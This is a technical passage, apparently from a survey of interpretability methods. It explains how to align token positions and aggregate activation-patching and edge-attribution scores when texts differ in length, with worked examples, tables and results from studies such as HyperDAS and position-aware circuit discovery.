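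They add this term, with an adjustable weight, to the loss that Boundless DAS uses to learn its directions. On a Llama-based model, small weights reduced the divergence, and the swaps changed the model's answers as often as before. In a synthetic task with ten classes, a version applied only to the relevant directions lowered the measured divergence from 0.032 to 0.007, and the learned directions transferred better to classes left out of training.

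Grant and colleagues acknowledge that the loss reduces both harmless and harmful divergence, that they have no reliable way to tell the two apart, and that they have tried the modified version only in simple settings. The loss also requires an intervention with trainable parameters. Zero, mean and resample ablation have none, so only the paper's more general advice applies to them, which is to report how far the changed activations lie from natural ones and to repeat the intervention in different contexts. Repeating the intervention is easier with ordinary text than with templates, because the same word or phrase occurs in many different contexts.

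## Matching token positions between two texts of different length

A mean by role works only if we know which token in one text corresponds to which in another, and so does a patch between two texts of different length. A position alignment takes the position $t$ that receives the patch and returns the position $\pi(t)$ in the text that supplies the value:

$$h_{\ell,t}(x) \leftarrow h_{\ell,\pi(t)}(x')$$

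If both texts have the same structure and the same number of tokens, $\pi(t)=t$, and some studies discard all pairs that don't meet this condition. In the travel-blog pair, "was" is at position 6 after "Colosseum" and at position 4 after "Louvre", so $\pi(6)$ should be 4. A rule can also return nothing for a token that has no counterpart.

### Looking up a named position

The most direct rule gives each role a name and uses a function to find it in any text. The MIB benchmark works this way. Its example code for multiple-choice questions, *token_position.py* by amueller, defines two positions. One is the last token of the prompt. The code tokenises the prompt and returns the number of tokens minus 1, because it counts from 0. The other is the letter in front of the correct option, which takes four steps to find:

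1. The task's own algorithm, which knows the right answer, returns the letter, for example "B".
2. A search goes through all capital letters that stand alone in the prompt and takes the first "B".
3. The function cuts the prompt directly after this letter and tokenises only the part before the cut.
4. It returns the number of tokens in that part minus 1.

If the part before the cut has 31 tokens, its last token is at index 30. In the counterfactual prompt, the correct letter might be a "D" at index 44, and the patch then goes from index 44 to index 30. The prompts can differ in length and in the order of their options.

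The function helpfully stops with an error if the search finds no matching letter, but it gives no warning when it matches the wrong one. For example, when the correct option is "A" and the question begins "A box contains", the function returns the position of the article. A template can avoid such questions, but "A" and "I" are common words in ordinary English.

Step 4 also assumes that the cut text splits into the same tokens as the start of the full text, but a cut inside a word can change the split. Suppose a tokenizer has a single token for "ampicillin", at index 7, and we want the end of the stem "ampi". The fragment might split into "amp" and "i", so the function would return 8, the index of the word after the drug. A cut after a lone letter rarely causes this, so the risk is mainly for researchers who reuse the code for parts of words. Tokenizing the full text once and looking up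 which token contains the character is safer. Both functions also fail if the tokenizer appends anything to the text, such as an end marker, because the last index then belongs to the addition.

*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* names 16 positions in each prompt, including the time horizon, the reward of each option and the last token of several sections. The positions are easy to find because the prompts have fixed headings. In ordinary text, someone has to label the tokens' roles first, and labeling a whole dataset requires a schema, as discussed in the next section.

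### Tokens that every text has

The final token can be matched without a label because counting from the end locates it in a prompt of any length. The same is true of the fixed tokens that follow the user's message in a chat format. The Qwen model in the temporal preference study has four: a marker that closes the user's turn, a line break, a marker that opens the next turn, and the word "assistant". The study used a model without a thinking mode partly because a block of reasoning would shift the positions.

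Neighbouring fixed tokens can still hold different information. In the study's two-dimensional plots of the activations, prompts that led to short-term and long-term choices overlapped heavily at the closing marker and separated cleanly at "assistant". The plots are only descriptive, but they suggest that an error of two or three positions could change a patching result considerably.

A patch at a fixed token can only detect information that has already reached that token. In Nanda's indirect object example, the effect moved from the name to the final token around layers 7 and 8. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) reports a similar shift in three language models that had to repeat the subject of an earlier sentence. In the travel-blog sentence, patching only the last "in" could find the components that deliver "Rome" but would miss the earlier ones that link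 "Colosseum" to the city.

### Copying the shared prefix

*reward-lens*, which patches between a preferred and a rejected answer, cuts the source activations to the target's length and copies them along the "shared prefix" of the two texts. The copy must continue past the identical tokens into the answers, where it matches tokens by index alone, because patching only identical tokens would have no effect and the library's paper reports large effects. For one pair of answers, patching the first MLP changed the reward by 30.31, compared with an average difference of 6.4 between preferred and rejected answers in that category.

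This copying rule could explain part of the paper's main result. Suppose the prompt has 20 tokens, the preferred answer 80 and the rejected answer 50. A patch from the rejected text into the preferred one overwrites positions 1 to 70 and leaves the last 30 unchanged. A reward model computes its score from the final token, and the last MLP affects only its own position, so patching that MLP can't change the score, however important it is. The paper finds almost no patching effect for the late MLPs and concludes that other components compensate for them. Where the rejected answer was shorter, the copying rule alone would produce this result for the last layer. Where it was longer, the final token received an activation from the middle of a different answer. Repeating the experiment on answers of equal length would separate the two explanations.

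For the travel-blog pair, the identical prefix is just "The".

### Padding to equal length

Early interchange experiments on MQNLI, a dataset of artificial sentences, made all sentences the same length by padding them with empty tokens. Each sentence had slots for words such as quantifiers, adjectives and nouns. A quantifier could be one word ("every") or two ("not every"), so one-word quantifiers got an empty token. Sentences without "does not" got two empty tokens in its place. The researchers could then specify by hand, once for all sentences, which positions belonged to each of the 14 variables in their algorithm.

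The models in those experiments learned the task from sentences with empty tokens. A pretrained language model hasn't been trained this way, so the padding usually has to consist of real words, as in CircuitKIT's padding option. "The great big Louvre was shut" puts "was" back at position 6 if both adjectives are single tokens, but it also adds a description and matches "great" with the first piece of "Colosseum". Two neutral tokens at the start of the text would instead align the two pieces of "Louvre" with the last two of "Colosseum", as well as everything after the name, leaving only "The" out of place. Padding at the end would not realign the tokens, because their positions start to differ at the name.

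*Mixing Mechanisms* (2025), a study of how models track which entities belong together, offers some evidence on how much neutral text affects patching. It padded contexts containing 3 to 19 entities with sentences that mention no entities, to match the length of contexts with 20. The patching effects shifted slightly, but their overall pattern stayed the same. The study added the padding to rule out text length as an explanation, not to align individual tokens, so the result doesn't show whether padding inside a phrase would also have little effect.

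### Interpolating between anchors

To map positions between prompts of different length, the temporal preference study locates anchors in both, such as section headings, option labels, rewards and times, and adds the start and end of the text. Between two neighbouring anchors, it spreads the positions evenly:

$$p' = a_{\text{dst}} + \frac{p-a_{\text{src}}}{b_{\text{src}}-a_{\text{src}}}\,(b_{\text{dst}}-a_{\text{dst}})$$

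Here $p$ is the source position, $a$ and $b$ are the anchors on either side of it, and $p'$ is the matching position in the destination. If source tokens 10 to 16 correspond to destination tokens 10 to 13, position 14 maps to 10 + (4/6) × 3 = 12. The whole segment looks like this:

| Source position | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result of the formula | 10 | 10.5 | 11 | 11.5 | 12 | 12.5 | 13 |
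| Rounded down | 10 | 10 | 11 | 11 | 12 | 12 | 13 |

Mapping the long segment to the short one gives three destination positions two candidates each, so the code needs a rule for choosing between them. In the opposite direction, positions 10 to 13 map to 10, 12, 14 and 16. Nothing maps to 11, 13 or 15, so they keep their old activations and the patched segment contains activations from both texts. Denoising and noising results can therefore differ just because the map runs in opposite directions.

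Rounding can also match a token to the wrong word. Suppose the anchors in the travel-blog pair are the first token of the name and the word "was", so that positions 2 and 6 map to 2 and 4. The last piece of "Colosseum", at position 5, then maps to 3.5. Rounding down gives 3, the last piece of "Louvre", but Python's standard rounding function gives 4, which is "was". Adding an anchor at the last token of each name would prevent this.

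Even with good anchors, the formula relies on roles being evenly spaced between them. "In the summer of 2031" and "by 2031 at the latest" both contain a year, but it comes at the end of the first and near the beginning of the second. The map also can't handle changes of order, such as two clauses swapping places. In principle, one could measure the resulting error by taking pairs that align exactly, lengthening one text with neutral words, and comparing the effects under interpolation with the original effects.

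The error should matter little when the study patches the residual stream across layers at a single position, just before the model states its choice. It matters more when the study sweeps across token positions in steps of 1, 5 or 10 tokens.

### Letting a network choose the positions

All the rules above rely on a person to decide which tokens correspond. *HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trains a network to decide this instead. The network receives two texts and a description of a concept, such as "the country of a city". The texts can be as different as "Vienna is in" and "I love Paris". Here the network matches "nna", the last piece of "Vienna", with "Paris", and the patch changes the model's answer to "France".

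The network reads the model's activations on both texts. It gives each pair of a receiving token $b$ and a source token $c$ a score $G_{b,c}$ between 0 and 1, and it also scores the option of leaving $b$ alone. During training, the replacement is a weighted mixture:

$$\tilde h_b = G_{b,\text{self}}\,\bar h_b + \sum_c G_{b,c}\,\hat h_c$$

Here $\bar h_b$ is the receiving token's own activation and the $\hat h_c$ are the activations of the source tokens. The patch changes only 128 of the 4,096 dimensions, which the network also selects based on the concept. When Sun and colleagues test the method, they replace the mixture with discrete choices, pairing two tokens only if their score is the highest for both.

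The evaluation uses Llama3-8B on RAVEL, a benchmark that tests whether a patch changes the intended attribute and leaves others alone. If the patch targets Albert Einstein's field of study and takes its value from Marie Curie, the answer should change from physics to chemistry. If it targets his year of birth, the field should stay physics. The table shows the average of the success rates on both kinds of test, in percent. The baseline, MDAS, always patches the last token of the name.

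| Type of entity | Last token (MDAS) | HyperDAS | HyperDAS, symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 66.9 | 82.4 | 83.9 |
| Nobel laureates | 74.8 | 75.3 | 73.8 |
| Occupations | 69.4 | 74.8 | 68.1 |
| Physical objects | 91.5 | 95.0 | 96.2 |
| Verbs | 77.0 | 96.0 | 62.6 |

Across all five types, Sun and colleagues report 76.0% for the baseline, 84.7% for HyperDAS and 76.9% for the symmetric version. HyperDAS needed about 2.4 times as much computation as the baseline. It also chooses the dimensions differently, so its lead doesn't measure the effect of token choice alone.

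The symmetric version matters for interpreting the scores because, if a concept is located at a token, we should be able to both read it and overwrite it there. For city names of three tokens, the unrestricted version reads from the last token in at least 95% of cases but mostly writes to the second-to-last. The symmetric version has to treat both texts alike and selects the last token in both. It beats the baseline of simply taking the last token by a wide margin for cities but loses by almost as much for verbs, so its average advantage is close to zero.

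A network trained to make patches succeed may produce the effect it is supposed to detect. Sun and colleagues discuss this criticism and describe two ways it happened in their own experiments. In one, the network's input included the words that name the attribute being queried. When the text ended in "is a city in the country of" and the instruction was to locate the latitude, the network learned to do nothing. This left the country unchanged, which counted as a success even though the network had located nothing. Sun and colleagues therefore hide those words from the network.

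The other problem came from the mixtures. Training includes a penalty that discourages matching one source token with many receiving tokens. The network copied the last token of the name almost everywhere without this penalty, and blended all source activations together when the penalty was too large. With mixtures allowed, both variants scored about 94%, the same as the version with a suitable penalty, but both failed when the network had to make definite choices. A high score with mixtures is therefore not evidence that the network has found the right tokens.

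Even when the network clearly chooses a position, this doesn't show that the model stores attributes there. In layer 29, for example, the network often writes to punctuation in prompts formatted as computer data. The model may store attributes at those tokens, or patching them may just be an effective way to steer the output. One could train the same network on randomly reassigned answers. If it then produced those answers on new texts, it would be able to supply information that the model doesn't associate with those texts.

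HyperDAS is the rule closest to working on ordinary text, because the RAVEL sentences it was trained on vary more than a template does. But for cities alone, its training used about 35,000 examples in which the answer should change and 49,500 in which it should not, and a researcher with one travel blog does not have a collection like that.

### First token, last token or the whole name

Most of these rules don't specify which token of a longer name to patch. Many studies use the last one, since it is the only token of the name that can receive information from all the others. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) summarises the usual account of factual recall, in which early attention layers gather information from the name's tokens at the last one, MLPs add facts about the entity there, and the end of the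 prompt later retrieves the relevant fact.

Mo and colleagues measured the difference on drug names. In Meditron3, a medical language model, the peak patching effects in the multiple-choice task were as follows:

| Patched token | Layer of the peak | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| First token of the name | 1 | 0.004 |
| Second-to-last token of the name | 3 | 0.086 |
| Last token of the name | 4 | 0.176 |
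| First token after the name | 14 | 0.011 |
| Final token of the prompt | 25 | 0.273 |

The last token of the name had twice the effect of the one before it and about 50 times that of the first. These differences are probably larger for drug names than for other names, because the informative part of a name like "ampicillin" is its ending. HyperDAS selects several tokens in 53% of cases, which suggests that the last token isn't always enough.

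Hochman and colleagues avoid the choice by treating all tokens of a name as one position and overwriting them together. This captures the information wherever it is in the name, but the replacement name must have the same number of tokens. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* also groups positions, patching all changed tokens at once and, separately, all unchanged ones. It divides each group's effect by the number of positions in the group, so that larger groups don't look more important just because of their size.

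Overwriting the whole name at one layer can still leave some information about the original name in place. Hochman and colleagues first determined the layer after which the name needs no further processing, on average about layer 5 in LLaMA 3.1 8B and layer 8 in Qwen3 8B. They then supplied the finished representation to all higher layers but left a different name in the lower ones. LLaMA failed to give the right answer in 44.5% of cases and Qwen in 56.1%, apparently because information about the other name had already passed from the lower layers to the later words.

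If the names have different numbers of tokens, the simplest option is to patch only the last token of each name. The three earlier tokens of "Colosseum" are then left unpatched, and later tokens can still attend to them, so the patch may look weaker than it would if the whole name had changed.

Averaging over a name's tokens gives one vector for a name of any length, but the strength of that vector depends on the number of tokens. Suppose the relevant value is 8 at the last token and 0 at the others. The average is 2 for a four-token name and 4 for a two-token name, although both names carry the same information. The model may also never produce the averaged vector, which brings back the problem of divergent activations.

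### When a vector moves to another index

If $\pi(t)$ differs from $t$, the patch puts a vector at an index where the model didn't compute it. *Prompt Compression via Activation Aggregation* (2026) compresses a whole prompt into a single vector and inserts it near a placeholder token. Accuracy on simple tasks fell as the vector moved away from the placeholder in either direction, but the choice of placeholder made little difference. The index itself or the neighbouring tokens could have caused the drop. How much the index matters depends on how the model represents position.

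Models with absolute position encoding, such as GPT-2, add a vector for each token's index to its embedding. If we copy an activation from index 14 to index 12, it may bring the label "14" with it. The receiving text then contains two tokens labelled 14 and none labelled 12. *How Vision Transformers Represent Position* (2026) found about 20 features that hold such labels in image models with absolute encoding. Moving these features between parts of the image lowered classification accuracy by 24 to 31 percentage points. Misplaced labels can therefore reduce a model's accuracy, though a shift of two tokens in a text may do much less damage.

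Llama, Qwen and many other recent models use rotary encoding, which adds nothing to the residual stream. As *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (2023) describes, it acts on the queries and keys, the vectors that determine how much one token attends to another. It rotates each pair of dimensions by an angle that grows with the index. For one such pair, the attention score between a query at index $i$ and a key at index $j$ is

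$$s_{ij} = q_i^\top R\big((j-i)\theta\big)\,k_j$$

where $R$ is the rotation and $\theta$ its angle per token. The score depends on the distance between the tokens and not directly on their indices. The model applies the rotation anew in every layer, so a residual-stream vector that we move from 14 to 12 gets the rotation for 12. This doesn't work for a stored key that already contains its rotation. A query at index 20 would treat a key moved from 14 to 12 as if it were 6 tokens away instead of 8.

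*How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2023) changed the rotary positions of entities and their attributes to see whether the model would assign the attributes to the wrong entities. The model's behaviour changed little, apart from a bias that grew gradually with the shift. This is encouraging for small shifts, although the task depends on which attributes belong to which entities, not on exact positions.

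Rotary models still contain some information about absolute position. *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* proves that a model can recover absolute position in the first layer even without position encoding, because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, trace this information to two sources in trained rotary models. One is the same restriction on attention, because the number of tokens each token divides its attention among depends on its position. The other is the first token, which attends only to itself and leaves a fixed trace that later tokens read.

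The first source suggests that shifts matter most near the start of a text. A token that spreads its attention evenly gives each visible token 1/12 of its attention at position 12 and 1/14 at position 14, a drop of 14%. Between positions 512 and 514, the drop is 0.4%. Real attention is rarely even, so these numbers only indicate the trend. The landmark in the travel-blog sentence comes at the beginning, where the problem would be greatest.

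A correction may be possible. *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors* (2024) splits each activation into a positional vector $p_{\ell,t}$, which is the same for all texts, and a remainder that depends on the content. We could estimate the positional vector by averaging over many texts and exchange it during the patch:

$$h_{\ell,12}(x) \leftarrow h_{\ell,14}(x') - p_{\ell,14} + p_{\ell,12}$$

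This assumes that position and content simply add up, which would need testing for the model in question.

Researchers can also measure the effect of a shift directly. They put two neutral tokens in front of the clean text, run the model on this longer version, and patch its activations into the original at the same words. The texts are otherwise identical, so the output should hardly change. Any change comes from the shift and the neutral tokens together, so a patching effect of similar size between two different texts would be weak evidence that the patched component matters.

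## Combining results across texts of different length

The rules above match one text with its counterfactual, but researchers usually search for a circuit with hundreds of such pairs, because a circuit is meant to explain how a model does a task. A component's effect on a single pair depends partly on the particular words, so a head that matters for "Colosseum" may hardly matter for "Pantheon". Researchers therefore score every component on every pair, average each component's scores, and build the circuit from the components with the highest averages.

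Averaging scores by position has the same problem as the mean by position. Position 7 is "shut" in the travel-blog sentence but "Pantheon" in a post that begins "After a long lunch near the Pantheon", assuming each earlier word is one token. The mismatch remains even if each post aligns token for token with its counterfactual, because the posts still don't align with each other.

Haklay and colleagues describe two ways earlier studies avoided the problem. With full alignment, all texts come from one template and have the same number of tokens, as in the greater-than task. With partial alignment, the texts vary but share a few roles. For the indirect object task, Wang and colleagues picked five by hand: the recipient's name, the giver's name at its first mention, the token after it, the giver's name at its second mention, and the last token.

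Automatic searches often use no alignment. They sum a component's scores over all positions in a text, then average these sums over texts of any length. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), a study of how consistent circuits are, sums its scores this way.

### Estimating every patch from gradients

These searches usually score edges, the connections that carry one component's output to the input of a later component. According to *Beyond Patching* (2026), GPT-2 Small has on the order of 10,000 edges, and patching each one separately takes a forward pass per edge for every pair of texts. Edge attribution patching, which Syed and colleagues introduced in 2023, estimates all the effects together. For an edge $e$ from component $u$ to component $v$, the estimate is

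$$g(e) = (z_u^* - z_u)^\top \nabla_v M(x)$$

Here $z_u$ is the output of $u$ on the clean text, $z_u^*$ is its output on the counterfactual text, and the gradient $\nabla_v M(x)$ is the rate at which the output measure changes with each number in the input of $v$. Suppose that $u$ outputs (2, 1) on the clean text and (0, 1.5) on the counterfactual text, and that the gradient is (1.5, −2). Then $z_u^* - z_u$ is (−2, 0.5) and the estimate is (−2)(1.5) + (0.5)(−2) = −4, so patching this edge should lower the logit difference by about 4. One forward pass on each text and one backward pass are enough to compute the estimates for all edges.

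The formula assumes that the output changes linearly as the activation moves from one value to the other. *MINAR* (2026), which applies the method to networks that run graph algorithms, describes the formula as the first-order term of a Taylor expansion. The formula fails where the output has levelled off. Suppose the output equals the activation up to 3 and stays at 3 beyond that. Patching an activation of 5 with 0 then lowers the output by 3, but the formula gives an estimate of zero because the gradient at 5 is zero.

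A common remedy is to average the gradient over several points between the two texts. In this example, the gradient is 1 at activations of 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 and 0 at 3.5 and 4.5. The average gradient is 0.6, and multiplying it by the difference of −5 gives the correct −3. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* uses five points, which makes the method about five times slower. The points lie between the token embeddings of the two texts, so the two texts in a pair must have the same length.

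*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) uses this version because the plain estimate is "often inaccurate in practice". Other evidence on the plain estimate is mixed. Haklay and colleagues cite Syed and colleagues' finding that it outperforms ACDC, a search that actually patches each edge, but *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports that the estimated circuits perform much worse than ACDC circuits with the same number of edges. It seems safest to use the estimates for screening. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, describes the usual practice as ranking edges by such scores and then confirming the results with real patches.

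### What a sum over positions hides

Suppose that three edges have the following scores at the four positions of a text:

| Edge | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Sum | Sum of absolute scores | Largest absolute score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +9 | −8 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 17 | 9 |
| B | +7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| C | +2 | +2 | +2 | +2 | 8 | 8 | 2 |

The plain sum ranks A last, although A has the two largest effects in the table, because those effects have opposite signs and nearly cancel. This might happen with a head that pushes toward the right answer at one token and away from it at another. The sum ranks C first, above B, because C's four small effects add up to slightly more than B's single large one. Haklay and colleagues call the first problem "cancellation" and the second "overestimation".

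They measured both problems with GPT-2 Small on the indirect object task. For cancellation, they compared a ranking by the sum of absolute scores with one that first adds up the signed scores within each text. For overestimation, they compared the sum of absolute scores with the largest absolute score. As a control, they applied the same rule to three different subsets of the texts. The table shows how many of the top edges differ between two rankings.

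| Share of edges taken | Cancellation | Control | Overestimation | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 17.1% | 3.9% | 17.5% | 3.6% |
| Top 5% | 13.4% | 2.4% | 14.6% | 2.1% |
| Top 10% | 12.1% | 2.3% | 12.4% | 2.2% |

Changing the rule thus replaces about one in six of the most important edges, over four times as many as changing the texts.

The evidence for cancellation is stronger than the evidence for overestimation, since a near-zero sum clearly misrepresents edge A. The overestimation figure shows only that two reasonable rules produce different rankings. It doesn't show which ranking is right, because many small effects can matter more than one large effect. A better test is whether a circuit that distinguishes positions reproduces the model's behaviour with fewer edges.

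### Edges between positions

To build such a circuit, Haklay and colleagues give each component a separate copy at every position. An edge within one position works as before. But information also moves between positions inside attention heads, and the formula for edge attribution patching doesn't cover this. The output of a head at position $t$ is

$$z_t = W_O \sum_{t' \le t} \alpha_{t,t'}\, v_{t'}, \qquad \alpha_{t,t'} = \operatorname{softmax}_{t'}\!\left(\frac{q_t \cdot k_{t'}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

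The value $v_{t'}$ is the information that position $t'$ offers. The query $q_t$ and the key $k_{t'}$ determine the attention weight $\alpha_{t,t'}$, which is the share of attention that $t$ gives to $t'$. $W_O$ converts the result into a contribution to the residual stream, and $d_k$ is the length of a key. Position-aware edge attribution patching, or PEAP, defines three edges from each $t'$ to $t$ and calculates how the head's output would change if a vector came from the counterfactual text:

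- For the value edge, the attention weights stay fixed and $v_{t'}$ changes. If $t$ gives $t'$ a weight of 0.7, then 70% of the change in the value reaches the output.
- For the key edge, $k_{t'}$ changes and the method recomputes the weights. The weight on $t'$ might fall from 0.7 to 0.4, while the weights on the other positions rise.
- For the query edge, the counterfactual query replaces the clean one only where it meets the key at $t'$.

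The score is the change in the head's output multiplied by the gradient at that output:

$$g(e) = (z_t^* - z_t)^\top \nabla_{z_t} M(x)$$

The method computes the effect inside the head exactly and approximates only what happens after it. When positions are treated separately, the graph grows to about 590,000 edges for GPT-2 Small on an average indirect object sentence, and to about 26 million for Llama-3-8B.

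The circuit starts with the model's output at the last token. At each step, the algorithm adds the edge with the highest absolute score among those that lead into a part already in the circuit. It stops at a chosen number of edges and then deletes every part that has no path from the input.

Haklay and colleagues first tried position-aware circuits on the greater-than task, where all texts align. They used 500 texts to find circuits for GPT-2 Small and another 500 to test them. The position-aware circuits were about as faithful as circuits that ignore positions but had orders of magnitude fewer edges. Part of this reduction is automatic, because a circuit that ignores positions must include an edge at all 12 tokens of the prompt even if the edge matters at only one.

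### Treating a phrase as one position

When texts differ in length, Haklay and colleagues divide them into spans according to a schema, an ordered list of span types that covers every token. One of their sentences is "The war lasted from 1453 to 14", and a variant replaces "war" with "Black Plague". If each of these words is one token, the subject takes up position 2 in the first sentence and positions 2 and 3 in the second, but it counts as a single position in the schema for both.

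Suppose that an edge scores 6 at "war", 1 at "Black", 4 at "Plague" and 0 everywhere else. Averaging by position gives 3.5 at position 2, where "war" meets "Black", and 2 at position 3, where "lasted" meets "Plague". The schema puts all of these scores in one place. The subject scores 6 in the first sentence and 1 + 4 = 5 in the second, for an average of 5.5. In general, the score of an edge $e$ between spans is

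$$g_S(e) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D}\; \sum_{e' \in f_x(e)} g_x(e')$$

Here $D$ is the set of texts, $g_x(e')$ is the score of the token-level edge $e'$ in text $x$, and $f_x(e)$ contains all token-level edges that belong to $e$. If $e$ connects two different spans, $f_x(e)$ contains an edge for every pair of tokens with one token from each span.

The same greedy algorithm then builds a circuit of edges between spans. Because the model processes tokens, Haklay and colleagues convert the circuit back to token-level edges to test it. For each text, they keep all token-level edges that belong to a selected span-level edge and ablate the rest. If the circuit contains the subject edge from the example, they keep one token-level edge for "war" and two for "Black Plague". They report the average circuit size over all texts, which is 1.5 edges in this example.

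Summing over the whole text is the same as using a schema with one span, and full alignment is the same as using a schema with one span per token. Most useful schemas have a number of spans between these two extremes.

### Drafting the schema with a language model

Writing a schema by hand takes knowledge of both the dataset and the model under study, and someone then has to label every text. Haklay and colleagues automated both steps with a language model:

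1. The language model sees three groups of five texts and drafts a schema for each group.
2. It receives all 15 texts and the three drafts, and merges them into one schema.
3. It tries to apply the merged schema to each of the 15 texts, with up to three attempts per text and feedback on its errors. If fewer than 80% succeed, the process starts again.
4. It divides every text in the full dataset into the spans of the schema.
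5. A program checks that each text has all the spans in the right order and that every token belongs to exactly one span. A run counts as successful if at least 90% of the texts pass, and the researchers drop the others.

A span may be empty, but only after the language model has tried several times to fill it.

This procedure takes no account of how the model under study processes the texts. A language model might group "17" and "45" into one span called "start year" because that is sensible English, while the model under study uses the two tokens differently. A second version of the pipeline therefore marks the tokens that influence the output most. It calculates a saliency score $s(t)$ from each token's embedding and the gradient at that embedding. The mask then marks a token if

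$$\frac{e^{s(t)}}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{s(i)}} > \frac{1}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens. For four tokens with saliencies of 2, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the shares are about 64%, 14%, 13% and 9%. The threshold is 25%, so the mask marks only the first token. The language model receives instructions to give a token its own span if the mask marks the same role in many texts.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet met the thresholds, while GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B did not. All three models date from 2024, and current ones would probably do better. Even with Claude, the pipeline was not very reliable. Haklay and colleagues ran it three times for each of 14 combinations of dataset, model under study and mask setting. By their figures, 28 of the 42 runs reached 90% validity, and the worst reached 48%.

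A valid division can still be wrong, so a person checked by applying the same schemas by hand. The person and Claude agreed on an average of 81.5% to 100% of the spans, depending on the dataset and method. The researchers had no automatic way to find the remaining errors, so the mislabelled texts stayed in the data.

### Results on names, years and pronouns

On all three tasks, the position-aware circuits could be much smaller than circuits that ignore positions and still predict the same next token as the full model. The comparison between schemas gave more mixed results.

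In the greater-than task, the human schema and the one made with the mask both separate the first two digits of the start year from the last two. Without the mask, Claude put all four digits into one span, and the small circuits were less faithful, probably because the counterfactual changes only the last two digits. With one span for the whole year, keeping an edge at "45" also means keeping it at "17", which uses up part of a small circuit. At larger sizes, the schema made without the mask did better.

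In the indirect object task, the automatic schemas performed about as well as the human one for GPT-2 Small. For Llama-3-8B, Haklay and colleagues describe the automatic schemas in the main text as slightly better, and suggest that a schema designed around GPT-2 Small may not suit the larger model. However, they report in the appendix that the schemas did not differ significantly for Llama across repeated runs, so this explanation may not be needed.

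Winobias tests whether stereotypes about professions affect how a model interprets pronouns. A typical sentence is "The doctor offered apples to the nurse because she had too many of them", followed by "The pronoun she refers to the". The right answer is "doctor". Llama-3-8B answered correctly for only 34.5% of such sentences and chose the stereotypical profession for 64.8%. When the two professions were swapped so that the right answer fit the stereotype, it was correct 81.6% of the time. To find the components behind the bias, Haklay and colleagues used only sentences for which the model gave the stereotypical wrong answer.

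This task has no obvious counterfactual. We could change "she" to "he", swap the professions, or do both, and each edit would pick out a different part of the computation. Haklay and colleagues therefore replaced activations with their mean over 16 texts, which combined both pronouns with right answers that did and didn't fit the stereotype. They expected the mean to reveal more of the circuit for interpreting pronouns than any single edit would. Using a mean also requires choosing which tokens to average, and the paper doesn't specify whether they averaged by position, by span or over all tokens.

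The mask also improved the Winobias circuits. The main text calls the resulting schema comparable to the human one, but according to the appendix, the human schema gave the best predictions overall.

The smallest circuits often gave the right answer, although the full model had answered all of these sentences wrongly. As the circuits grew, the bias returned. The ratio version of faithfulness is negative when the circuit and the full model prefer different answers. If the full model prefers the wrong profession by 2 and the circuit prefers the right one by 1, the ratio is 1/(−2), or −0.5. Haklay and colleagues suggest that some components support both answers, but they did not analyse the components individually.

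All of these tests use sentences built from templates, not natural text. The indirect object sentences come from 15 templates, the Winobias sentences from 33 pairs of templates, and the greater-than sentences from one template. The results show that schemas can handle moderate variation in length and wording when the sentences share a structure.

### Where spans can mislead

Haklay and colleagues state two main limits. There is no gold standard for schemas, so nobody can say in advance which schema will give the best circuit. The spans must also occur in the same order in every text, because edges between positions run only forwards.

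The fixed order causes problems even with templates. Some indirect object sentences begin "When Mary and John" and others "When John and Mary", so the recipient comes first in some and second in others. Haklay and colleagues had to treat them as two datasets with separate schemas. A single schema could cover both by putting the two names into one span, but that would mix the signals that the task depends on. They also had to separate the Winobias sentences by whether the right answer is the first or second profession. Similarly, a travel blog post that mentions the dish before the river would need a different schema from one that mentions the river first.

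The formula for span scores has other limits that the paper doesn't discuss. The most direct is that opposite effects can still cancel when they are summed within a span. If the four positions in the table of edges A, B and C all belong to one span, edge A scores 1 and again comes last. The mask reduces this risk by giving influential tokens their own spans. It can't remove the risk, because it measures a token's overall influence on the output, and a single edge can still have opposite effects at two tokens with little overall influence.

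Edges can also score higher just because a span is long. If edge C has an effect of 2 at each token, it scores 8 in a span of four tokens and 16 in a span of eight. This bias can be stronger for edges between spans, because the number of token pairs is the product of the two lengths. In the human schema for the indirect object task, "to the store," and "gave a drink" are each one span. With one token for each word and for the comma, a value edge between them adds up 4 × 3 = 12 scores, compared with one for an edge between two names. Attention limits this growth somewhat, since a token's attention weights on earlier tokens can't add up to more than 1.

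Averaging over tokens instead of summing would remove the advantage of long spans, but it would dilute the score of an edge like B, which matters at only one token. Taking the largest absolute score in each span would preserve both A and B but ignore small effects that add up. Since no rule is right for every edge, researchers could report how much the circuit changes between two rules, as Haklay and colleagues did for whole texts.

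Scores with opposite signs can also cancel between texts. The formula averages signed scores, so an edge that scores +6 on half of the texts and −6 on the other half gets zero. The measurement of cancellation above excludes this effect because both rankings used absolute values when combining texts. Empty spans also pull the average toward zero. If an edge scores 10 on an optional phrase that only a fifth of the texts contain, its average over the dataset is 2.

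Dropping invalid texts can bias the result, as a length filter can. The 90% rule keeps this bias small, but a varied collection of ordinary texts would probably lose far more than 10%. The texts dropped would be the unusual ones that don't fit the schema.

These problems evidently did not ruin the circuits on the three tasks, since those circuits were more faithful at small sizes than circuits based on sums over whole texts. But a faithful circuit can leave out an edge like A if other edges have the same effect.

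### Scores without schemas

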